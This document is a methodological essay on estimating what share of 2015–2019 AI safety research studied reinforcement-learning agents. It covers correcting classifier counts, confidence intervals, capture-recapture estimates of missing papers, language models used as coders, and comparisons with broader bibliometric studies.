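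### Correcting a cheap classifier

Hand coding takes time, so a researcher with a long list might use a keyword search and then correct the total for the search's known errors. The correction requires the search's sensitivity, which is the share of RL papers it finds, and its specificity, which is the share of other papers it leaves out.

Suppose 100 of the 700 papers on a list study RL agents. A search with a sensitivity of 0.8 finds 80 of them. With a specificity of 0.9, it also wrongly flags 60 of the other 600. The search therefore flags 140 papers, or 20% of the list, when the true share is 14.3%.

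In practice the researcher knows only the 20% and the two error rates, and has to work backwards. If θ is the true share, the observed share *p* is

*p* = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect medical tests:

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.143

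The formula can give impossible answers. If the search had flagged only 8% of the papers, the corrected share would be −3%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such a result means the error rates don't fit the observed share, perhaps because the rates came from a different kind of list.

The error rates themselves come from hand-coding a random sample, so they are uncertain too. Edwards and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share:

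Var(θ) = [*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *a*(1 − *a*)θ² ÷ *m* + *b*(1 − *b*)(1 − θ)² ÷ *r*] ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)²

Here *a* is sensitivity, *b* is specificity and *n* is the number of papers searched. The hand-coded sample contains *m* RL papers and *r* others. Suppose a researcher hand-coded 70 papers, found 10 on RL agents and 60 on other subjects, and used all 70 to estimate the error rates above. If the 700 papers are a random sample of a larger literature, the standard error is 5.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval for the share runs from about 3% to 26%. Two thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity.

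Edwards and colleagues' own example has the same difficulty. In a survey, 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, largely because the study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV.

Missed cases and false alarms sometimes nearly cancel out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. In a test set, it missed 11 of 63 flawed add-ons and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 sound ones, and correcting for both errors only moved the overall figure from 26.1% to 26.5%. False alarms distort the estimate more when the category is very rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one item in 1,000 belongs to a category and 0.1% of the others are wrongly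 flagged, about half of all flagged items will be false alarms.

The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same throughout the list. Keyword searches of FLI's abstracts would violate this assumption, since they found all three strict grants in 2015 but missed the only one in 2018. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a test in which a language model graded two other models' answers to biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a grader no better than chance, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Applying one set of error rates to both models could make the less accurate one look clearly better. A researcher comparing the RL share in 2016 and 2019 should therefore hand-code a sample from each year.

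### Samples and complete lists

A share based on a random sample also needs an interval for sampling error. Suppose a coder draws 40 papers from a long invented list and finds 12 on RL agents. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula, is

[*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

With *p* = 0.30, *n* = 40 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs from about 18% to 45%.

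The first sample of ten technical entries from Larks's 2017 references had a broad share of 60%. Its Wilson interval runs from 31% to 83%, which includes the 37% for the whole list.

The share for FLI's 2015 round needs no sampling interval, because the list of winners is complete and the coder can read about all 24 technical projects. The coding is still uncertain, because some grants are mixed or disputed. A Wilson interval wouldn't describe other grants that FLI could have made, because the winners weren't a random sample of the proposals.

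*Whose Safety?* reports Wilson intervals for figures based on nearly every main-track paper at ten conferences, and notes that the intervals account for sampling error but not classification error. Classification error is the larger concern because so few papers were left out.

Repeated simulation can combine the sampling and classification errors in a count into one interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this to estimate how often different reviewers made similar points about a paper. In each round, the researchers drew a new sample of 82 papers from their original 82, allowing repeats, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity based on the size of their test set, and applied the Rogan-Gladen formula. They ran 10,000 rounds and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

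### Papers missing from the list

Two lists compiled separately can give a rough idea of how many papers both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose one invented list has 90 papers, another has 60, and 45 papers appear on both. The second compiler found half of the first list's papers. If that compiler also found half of all the papers that exist, then 60 is half of the total:

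total = 90 × 60 ÷ 45 = 120

The two lists together contain 105 different papers, so about 15 are missing from both.

This only works if appearing on one list doesn't make a paper more likely to appear on the other. The best records from this period don't meet that condition, because the sources listed for the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* include Larks's reviews and Shah's newsletter. Kirchner and colleagues' collection doesn't meet it either, because they started from the database. If the second compiler in the example had copied 15 of the 45 shared papers from the first list, that compiler would have found only 45 papers independently, 30 of them shared. The estimated total would rise to 90 × 45 ÷ 30 = 135, and the estimated number of missing papers would double from 15 to 30.

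Even without copying, the estimate would probably be too low. Larks and the database both concentrated on known safety organisations, so a university paper missing from one was likely to be missing from the other. A better test would start from an independent source, such as the complete proceedings of a 2018 conference. A coder could apply the database's membership rule to a random sample of those papers and count how many of the qualifying papers the database contains.

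Missing papers could raise or lower the RL share, depending on how many of them study RL agents. If 30 of the 105 known papers study RL agents, the share is 29%. Adding 15 missing papers could change it to between 25%, if none of them study RL agents, and 38%, if all do.

### Language models as coders

Language models can code far more abstracts than a person has time to read. Even GPT-3 did slightly better than crowd workers at applying Riedel and Deibel's inclusion rule. But a model's mistakes can be systematic, and coding more abstracts doesn't correct them.

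Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often such mistakes lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto was economically left-wing or right-wing, and collected 13 million labels from 18 models. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, once with the human labels and once with the models' labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest ones about half the time. On some tasks, models with accuracy above 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions more than half the time.

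The best models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are much weaker than those available in late 2026, so these error rates may now be too high. The study also found a risk that matters whichever model is used. A researcher could have produced a "significant" difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, just by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt. Someone who tries several prompts on a list of safety papers and reports one RL share could do the same unintentionally. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

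Models do better on some coding tasks than others. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), classifiers for hate speech on TikTok usually did better when trained on 24,774 labels from a GPT model than on 3,800 human labels, which cost about ten times as much. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specificComments in Human Experiments* (2026) reports poor results on more specialised material. *Where Does AI Innovation Go?* (2026) used a model to label research papers on AI and music, and checked its labels against those of two people on samples of 403 and 500 papers. The model was right about 94% of the time. At that accuracy, it would mislabel about 60 of 1,000 papers. If 150 of those 1,000 papers study RL agents, the measured RL share could be anywhere from 9% to 21%, depending on which papers are mislabelled.

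*Whose Safety?* is closer to the present problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used titles and abstracts to sort 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. A second model, Gemma 4, recoded samples of them. The models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics in 98% of cases (κ = 0.89). One of the authors then judged all 131 cases in the samples where the models had disagreed on an important label, and sided with DeepSeek in 96 (73%). But when the disagreement was about whether to keep a paper, the author sided with DeepSeek in only 12 of 30 cases. In the other 18, DeepSeek had kept a paper that didn't belong. Because the author checked only disagreements, the 73% isn't an accuracy rate, and any mistakes the models shared went unnoticed.

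The definition of safety affected the results more than these mistakes did. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) had classified papers from many of the same conferences, using a different model and a broader definition. *Whose Safety?* covered some of the papers that *Mind the Gap!* had labelled as safety, and classified only 27% of them as safety. The papers it moved to general machine learning included work on "conservative reinforcement learning", so the choice of definition also affects the RL share.

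Models may also classify papers from 2015 to 2019 using later categories, because their training data includes later descriptions of those papers. This error is easier to catch if the model has to quote the passage that supports each label, as *Whose Safety?* required for its labels about race.

In a 2026 project, Anthropic's model Claude read papers to build a searchable database of AI safety research since 2020. The compiler gathered about 350 papers from existing lists and Claude's suggestions, then collected roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them. Claude read, summarised and tagged the 3,000 or so that it confidently classified as safety research, and recorded details such as authors and year. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers.

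The database is useful for finding papers, but it needs more checks before anyone uses it to measure a share. The compiler published no error rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read about 70% of the papers and Claude Opus 4.6 read the rest, and the two models may make different mistakes. Blog posts are under-represented because the search relied on citations. The same search would also work badly for 2015 to 2019. It requires a paper to have three citations to earlier safety papers, which would exclude much of the early work because there were few such papers to cite in 2015.

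### Combining machine and human labels

For a list too long to code by hand, a researcher can have a model label every paper and have people label a random sample. Prediction-powered inference, which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes, combines the two:

share = *H* + λ(*M*ᵣ − *M*ₛ)

*H* is the share in the sample based on people's labels, *M*ₛ is the share in the same sample based on the model's labels, and *M*ᵣ is the share in the rest of the list based on the model's labels. The number λ sets how much weight the model's labels get.

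Suppose people code 100 papers from a list of 1,000 and find that 15 study RL agents. The model flags 21 of the same 100, including 14 of those 15, and 24% of the other 900. With λ = 1, the estimated share is 15% + (24% − 21%) = 18%. The model flags too many papers in both groups, so on average the subtraction cancels its bias.

With the human labels alone, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, and with λ = 1 it is about 6. The best value of λ here is 0.59, which gives an estimate of 16.8% and a margin of about 5 points. Getting the same precision from human labels alone would take about 200 papers instead of 100. In Fiedler's simulations, intervals from a version of this method stayed reliable even when the machine labels were poor, whereas Rogan-Gladen intervals that used one set of error rates for both groups did not.

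Two methods can get more out of the same human effort. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the model's probability for each label, instead of just a yes or no, can make the estimate more precise. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses the model's labels to choose which items people check next, and the interval remains valid whenever they stop checking.

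Most of these methods assume that the human labels are correct. Chew and Williams simulated lists of 50,000 items in which two coders labeled a tenth of the items and sometimes made the same mistakes. When the correction used only the coders' combined labels, 95% intervals contained the true share in 43% to 82% of simulations, depending on the quality of the labels. When it also used an expert's labels for some of those items, the intervals contained the true share in about 94% to 95% of simulations. They suggest having coders label 10% to 20% of a list and an expert review 10% to 25% of those labels.

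Baumann and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely too heavily on corrections. Mixing human and model labels without a correction produced false differences 30% to 38% of the time, against about 10% with 100 human labels alone. Corrections reduced false differences but increased the rate of missed real ones, in some cases by 60 percentage points. For a short list, like the 73 formal technical papers that safety organisations produced in 2019, it makes more sense for two people to code every paper.

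### A form for reporting the share

The table uses two real counts to show what a report of an RL share should include. The first covers FLI's technical projects from 2015, and the second the sample from Larks's reference lists for 2016 to 2018. The intervals treat every third entry as a random sample. Each combined range runs from the bottom of the interval when all disputed items count as "no" to the top of the interval when they all count as "yes".

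| | FLI, 2015 | Larks, 2016 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Items coded | All 24 technical projects | 57 technical entries, from a sample of 90 out of 274 |
| Strict share | 3 (12.5%) | 10 (18%) |
| Broad share | 5 (21%) | 22 (39%) |
| Keyword share | 5 (21%) | 6 (11%), titles only |
| Strict, if disputed items count | 4 (17%) | 13 (23%) |
| Broad, if disputed items count | 11 (46%) | 26 (46%) |
| Mixed items | 3; the strict share is 6% if each counts as half | None identified |
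| Sampling interval, strict | Not needed | 10% to 29% |
| Sampling interval, broad | Not needed | 27% to 52% |
| Combined range, strict | Not needed | 10% to 35% |
| Combined range, broad | Not needed | 27% to 58% |
| Agreement between coders | Not yet measured | Not yet measured |
| Known gaps | Research inside companies | Most work by DeepMind and OpenAI in 2016 |

A one-sentence summary should name the list and the rule for counting a work as RL. For the second count, it could read, "Of 57 technical works sampled from Larks's reference lists for 2016 to 2018, 10 (18%) studied RL agents, with a range of 10% to 35% after allowing for sampling and disputed classifications." A second coder would need to classify only 81 items to fill in the missing row on agreement.

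## Comparing the share with other studies and with AI research as a whole

Suppose a complete count found that 30% of safety research from 2015 to 2019 studied RL agents. If only 10% of all AI research did, safety researchers favoured RL three times as strongly as the field around them. If 30% of all AI research did, they were simply working on what everyone else worked on. Dividing one share by the other gives RL's relative concentration:

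relative concentration = RL share of safety research ÷ RL share of AI research

The ratio can be high even if RL isn't the main subject of safety research. If 15% of safety research and 5% of all AI research were about RL agents, the ratio would be 3, but 85% of safety research would be about something else.

### RL's share of AI research

*We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019), an article in MIT Technology Review, tracked the words in every abstract in the "artificial intelligence" section of the preprint server arXiv from 1993 to 18 November 2018. Mentions of RL rose quickly in the last few years of that period. Because this is a keyword count, it includes papers that mention RL only in passing. The article charts the RL share without printing the values, so it supports the claim that RL was becoming more popular but doesn't provide a precise figure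 to divide by.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, used software to extract topics from the titles and author keywords of 80,814 papers at five large conferences from 2017 to 2025. RL grew steadily and was the leading topic across the conferences when "large language models" overtook it in 2024. Even a leading topic can account for a small share of papers. In 2025, "large language models" was the topic of 1,296 of 19,800 papers, or 6.5%. Counting every paper with a keyword that contains "language model" raises the total to 3,720, or 19%. A count of RL papers could likewise depend on whether it includes labels such as "deep reinforcement learning".

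Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2019 Venue Overview* lists the eight most common keywords that authors gave for 1,579 submissions to a leading deep learning conference. It counts "reinforcement learning" (87 papers) and "Reinforcement Learning" (54) separately because their capitalization differs. If no paper used both, they cover 141 submissions, or 9%. "Deep reinforcement learning" isn't on the list, and the least common keyword listed appears 35 times, so including it could add at most 35 papers and raise the share to 11%.

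Subject areas are another possible measure. NeurIPS 2019 required authors to choose one primary area and allowed several secondary ones, mainly to help organisers find suitable reviewers. Counting only primary areas would miss papers that list RL as a secondary area, while counting all areas would include papers that only touch on it.

### When the ratio is meaningful

Two shares are comparable only if they come from the same counting rule, applied to the same part of each text, for the same years and similar kinds of publication. None of the figures above meets these conditions when paired with a count of safety research. The closest pair is the 9% to 11% for ICLR and the 11% of titles containing "reinforcement learning" in the sample from Larks's reviews. The ICLR figure counts keywords, and authors can choose keywords that don't appear in their titles. The Larks sample also covers 2016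 to 2018 and includes forum posts and work on logic, which are rare at a deep learning conference. The ratio of the two figures would reflect these differences as well as any real preference for RL.

The comparison also depends on which AI papers are counted. In 2019, two of Khanbayov and Kurban's five conferences, ACL for language and CVPR for computer vision, published 2,741 of the 5,438 papers. If nearly all the RL papers appeared at the other three, leaving out ACL and CVPR would double RL's share of AI research and halve its relative concentration in safety. Leaving them out makes sense when asking whether safety researchers followed fashions in general machine learning, but ACL should be included when assessing the complaint that they neglected language models.

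A researcher could make a fair calculation from existing records by searching for "reinforcement learning" in the titles of all 11,497 papers from the five conferences in 2017 to 2019, and in the titles of the formal technical papers in the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* for those years. A small sample of safety papers would give too imprecise an estimate. The title search found six matches among the 57 entries from Larks, a share with a 95% Wilson interval of 5% to 21%. If exactly 8% of AI titles contained the phrase (an invented figure), the relative concentration could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.6.

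### Searches of academic indexes

Other researchers have measured the safety literature with much larger collections. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019 on 11 areas, including ethics and policy. They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of the results were on topic. Their findings come from counting records, because they did not read all the papers.

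Their table of common tools and techniques gives the number of articles with each keyword. "Machine learning" comes first with 3,052, followed by "classification" with 2,089 and "deep learning" with 1,910. The last of the 11 entries is "knowledge based systems" with 636, and RL is not in the table. If the table includes every technique more common than its last entry, at most 636 articles had RL as a keyword, about a fifth of the number for machine learning.

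Some of that gap may come from the search terms. A paper on adversarial robustness only had to contain the phrase "adversarial examples", while one on value alignment had to contain "value alignment" or "alignment problem", plus both "artificial" and "ethics". A technical paper on inferring rewards that never used the word "ethics" would not appear. Work on safe exploration had to contain both that phrase and the abbreviation "AI", which someone writing about RL agents may have no reason to use. Juric and colleagues place safe exploration and reward hacking among the low-volume topics, but stricter searches will find fewer papers whatever researchers worked on. Juric and colleagues also expected value alignment to become the most important area in the long term, and thought RL and learned rewards would be very important to it.

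For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers with both a term for AI or machine learning and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, completed on 1 November 2023, returned 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential works added 117 more. They screened titles and abstracts, then read full texts, and kept 383 papers whose stated motivation included a clear need for safe AI algorithms.

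RL is prominent in this collection. The study's map of terms that occur together in titles and abstracts has four groups: safe RL, supervised learning, adversarial attacks, and a larger group about people and society. One of the study's categories of method, "agent simulations", covers safer ways to train agents and draws mainly on RL. It includes constrained MDPs, safe exploration, IRL and human oversight, so it is closer to the broad count than to the strict one.

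These groups of terms can't be converted into an RL share, however, because one abstract can contain terms from several groups. The study also classified papers by risk. The most common risk was noise and outliers, mostly a problem for classifiers, and unsafe exploration came fifth of eight. Counting only the papers on unsafe exploration would miss much of the work on RL agents, because RL research also appears under other risks. For example, IRL comes under "lack of control enforcement", and agents in changing environments come under "non-stationary distributions".

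### Maps built from citations and text

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) started from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's (CSET) map of science, which groups papers by their citations. They found 42 groups in which at least 5% of papers contained one of their safety keywords and at least half were about AI. They narrowed these to 13 by reading titles, and then to eight by checking random samples of papers. The eight groups contain 15,197 papers in total. They also estimated what proportion of each group was relevant, to within about 10 percentage points. Applying those estimates gives the last two columns of the table.

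| Area | Papers | Share | Estimated relevant papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | 40% | 5,640 | 44% |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | 33% | 4,200 | 33% |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | 27% | 2,896 | 23% |
| Total | 15,197 | 100% | 12,736 | 100% |

The appendix to the same study gives lower relevance estimates for two of the three reward-learning groups. With those estimates, reward learning's share of the relevant papers falls from 23% to 21%.

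Reward learning only partly overlaps with the broad count. More than half of the 4,039 papers belong to one group, on robots that learn from or work with people, and most of that group is about learning from demonstrations. A robot can copy a demonstration without inferring a reward, and Toner and Acharya call their decision to include this work borderline. If no paper in that group inferred a reward, only the other two groups would count, and they make up 12% of the 15,197 papers. But Toner and Acharya also warn that reward-learning research using deep RL may have landed in groups about ordinary deep RL, which they excluded. Work on keeping RL agents safe while they explore could be missing for the same reason. "Safe exploration" was one of their robustness keywords, but the three robustness groups that passed the screening are mainly about adversarial examples, other attacks, and testing.

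Kirchner and colleagues' 2022 study, which also appeared as *Researching Alignment Research*, grouped texts by content instead of citations. Their software represented each title and abstract as a list of 768 numbers, and they named the five resulting groups afterwards by skimming articles and looking at who wrote them. The group they called "agent alignment" contains 567 texts, which is 18% of the 3,201 texts in the five groups, or 20% of the 2,845 preprints and Alignment Forum posts in the study's list of sources.

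The share among the 707 preprints alone must be higher, since most work on agents appeared as preprints. If at least 284 of the 567 texts were among those preprints, work on agents made up at least 40% of them. If the 356 texts that make up the difference between the two totals were all preprints, the minimum would be 27%. Either figure may include some general robotics research.

Single labels also limit the grouping, since a paper on an RL agent that learns human preferences could fall under either "agent alignment" or "value alignment". *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the researchers' forum summary, lists the difference in format between preprints and forum posts as a possible source of bias in the text comparison. The researchers later added more preprints and found that the groups still occupied distinct regions of the map, but they did not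 regroup the enlarged collection from scratch.

### Do broad studies find less reward learning?

Reward learning is likely to make up a smaller share of the academic literature than of lists kept by the alignment community. A topic test admits thousands of papers on classifiers that a motive test would exclude. Academic indexes also miss much of the community's own writing. According to *Unintentional AI Safety Research*, about half of the respondents to a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues considered the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out forum posts and included preprints only when they found them through citations. Grouping papers by citation can also separate the community's papers from related technical work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was placed in a group of 1,268 papers on the future and risks of AI, which was not one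 of the eight groups Toner and Acharya included in their total.

Their figures nevertheless don't show a smaller share. Six of the 35 technical works that Larks described by organisation in 2018 develop or study ways to infer a reward from people:

- *Active Inverse Reward Design*
- *Where Do You Think You're Going?*
- *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*
- Shah's Value Learning sequence
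- FHI's paper on the impossibility of deducing preferences
- DeepMind's Atari agents that learn from preferences and demonstrations

That is 17%, somewhat below the 21% to 27% in Toner and Acharya's groups. The comparison is rough because theory lowers the share in Larks's list, while Toner and Acharya's total covers only three areas of safety and has no separate category for theory. It still doesn't support the idea that academics neglected reward learning.

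Toner and Acharya's description of the papers suggests why the academic share is so high. Much of this work came from robotics, where researchers wanted robots to respond better to individual users, and Toner and Acharya found it an awkward fit with AI safety. Someone compiling a list with the motive test would drop many of these papers, but also many on adversarial examples, so the share could rise or fall.

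Two later reports from CSET and its data project ETO mention reward learning less. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that about 30,000 safety articles appeared from 2017 to 2022, and highlights groups of papers on data poisoning, fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and unfamiliar inputs. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* found 18 groups of papers on trustworthy AI, with themes that include privacy, speech recognition and robotics. Neither list names reward learning, but the lists don't measure how many papers each theme has. Searching for "trustworthy" AI will also favour fairness and privacy over the training of agents.

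### Limiting the results to 2015 to 2019

Most of these collections extend beyond the period, and few of their published totals can be divided by year.

| Source | Years covered | Result closest to an RL share | Limiting it to 2015 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao | 1993 to November 2018 | Growing mentions in abstracts | Possible from the chart, except for the last 13 months |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | 2017 to 2025 | RL was the leading topic until 2024 | Possible from 2017, using the public code |
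| Paper Copilot | One conference, 2019 | 9% to 11% of submissions | Already within the period |
| Juric and colleagues | 1985 to 2019 | RL is not among the 11 listed techniques | Possible for topics with yearly charts, but not for the keyword table |
| Toner and Acharya | Up to about 2021 | 21% to 27% on reward learning | Possible only roughly, from yearly charts |
| *Researching Alignment Research* | Up to 2022 | 18% or 20% on agents | Possible by recounting the public dataset |
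| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Up to November 2023 | Safe RL is one of four groups of terms | Possible for risk types, from a yearly chart |

Restricting Toner and Acharya's groups to 2015 to 2019 could raise or lower the share. Reward learning was already producing papers steadily in the early 2010s, while robustness research only began growing quickly around 2017. Dropping the years before 2015 would therefore lower reward learning's share, and dropping those after 2019 would probably raise it. Repeating the study exactly would be difficult because CSET reorganised the map in August 2021, and the original groups no longer exist in the same form.

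More recent studies don't measure the reinforcement-learning share for 2015 to 2019. *Whose Safety?* starts in 2020, and IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* covers 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a plan to code at least 30 alignment papers, drawn separately from four areas: RL from human feedback, safety evaluation, interpretability and robustness. The researchers choose how many papers to take from each area, so the sample won't show how common each area is.

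The dataset from Kirchner and colleagues is the best one to recount because it is public and covers both preprints and forum posts. A coder could select the texts from 2015 to 2019, apply the five questions to all those in the agent and value groups, and check a random sample from the other three groups for RL papers that the algorithm placed there.
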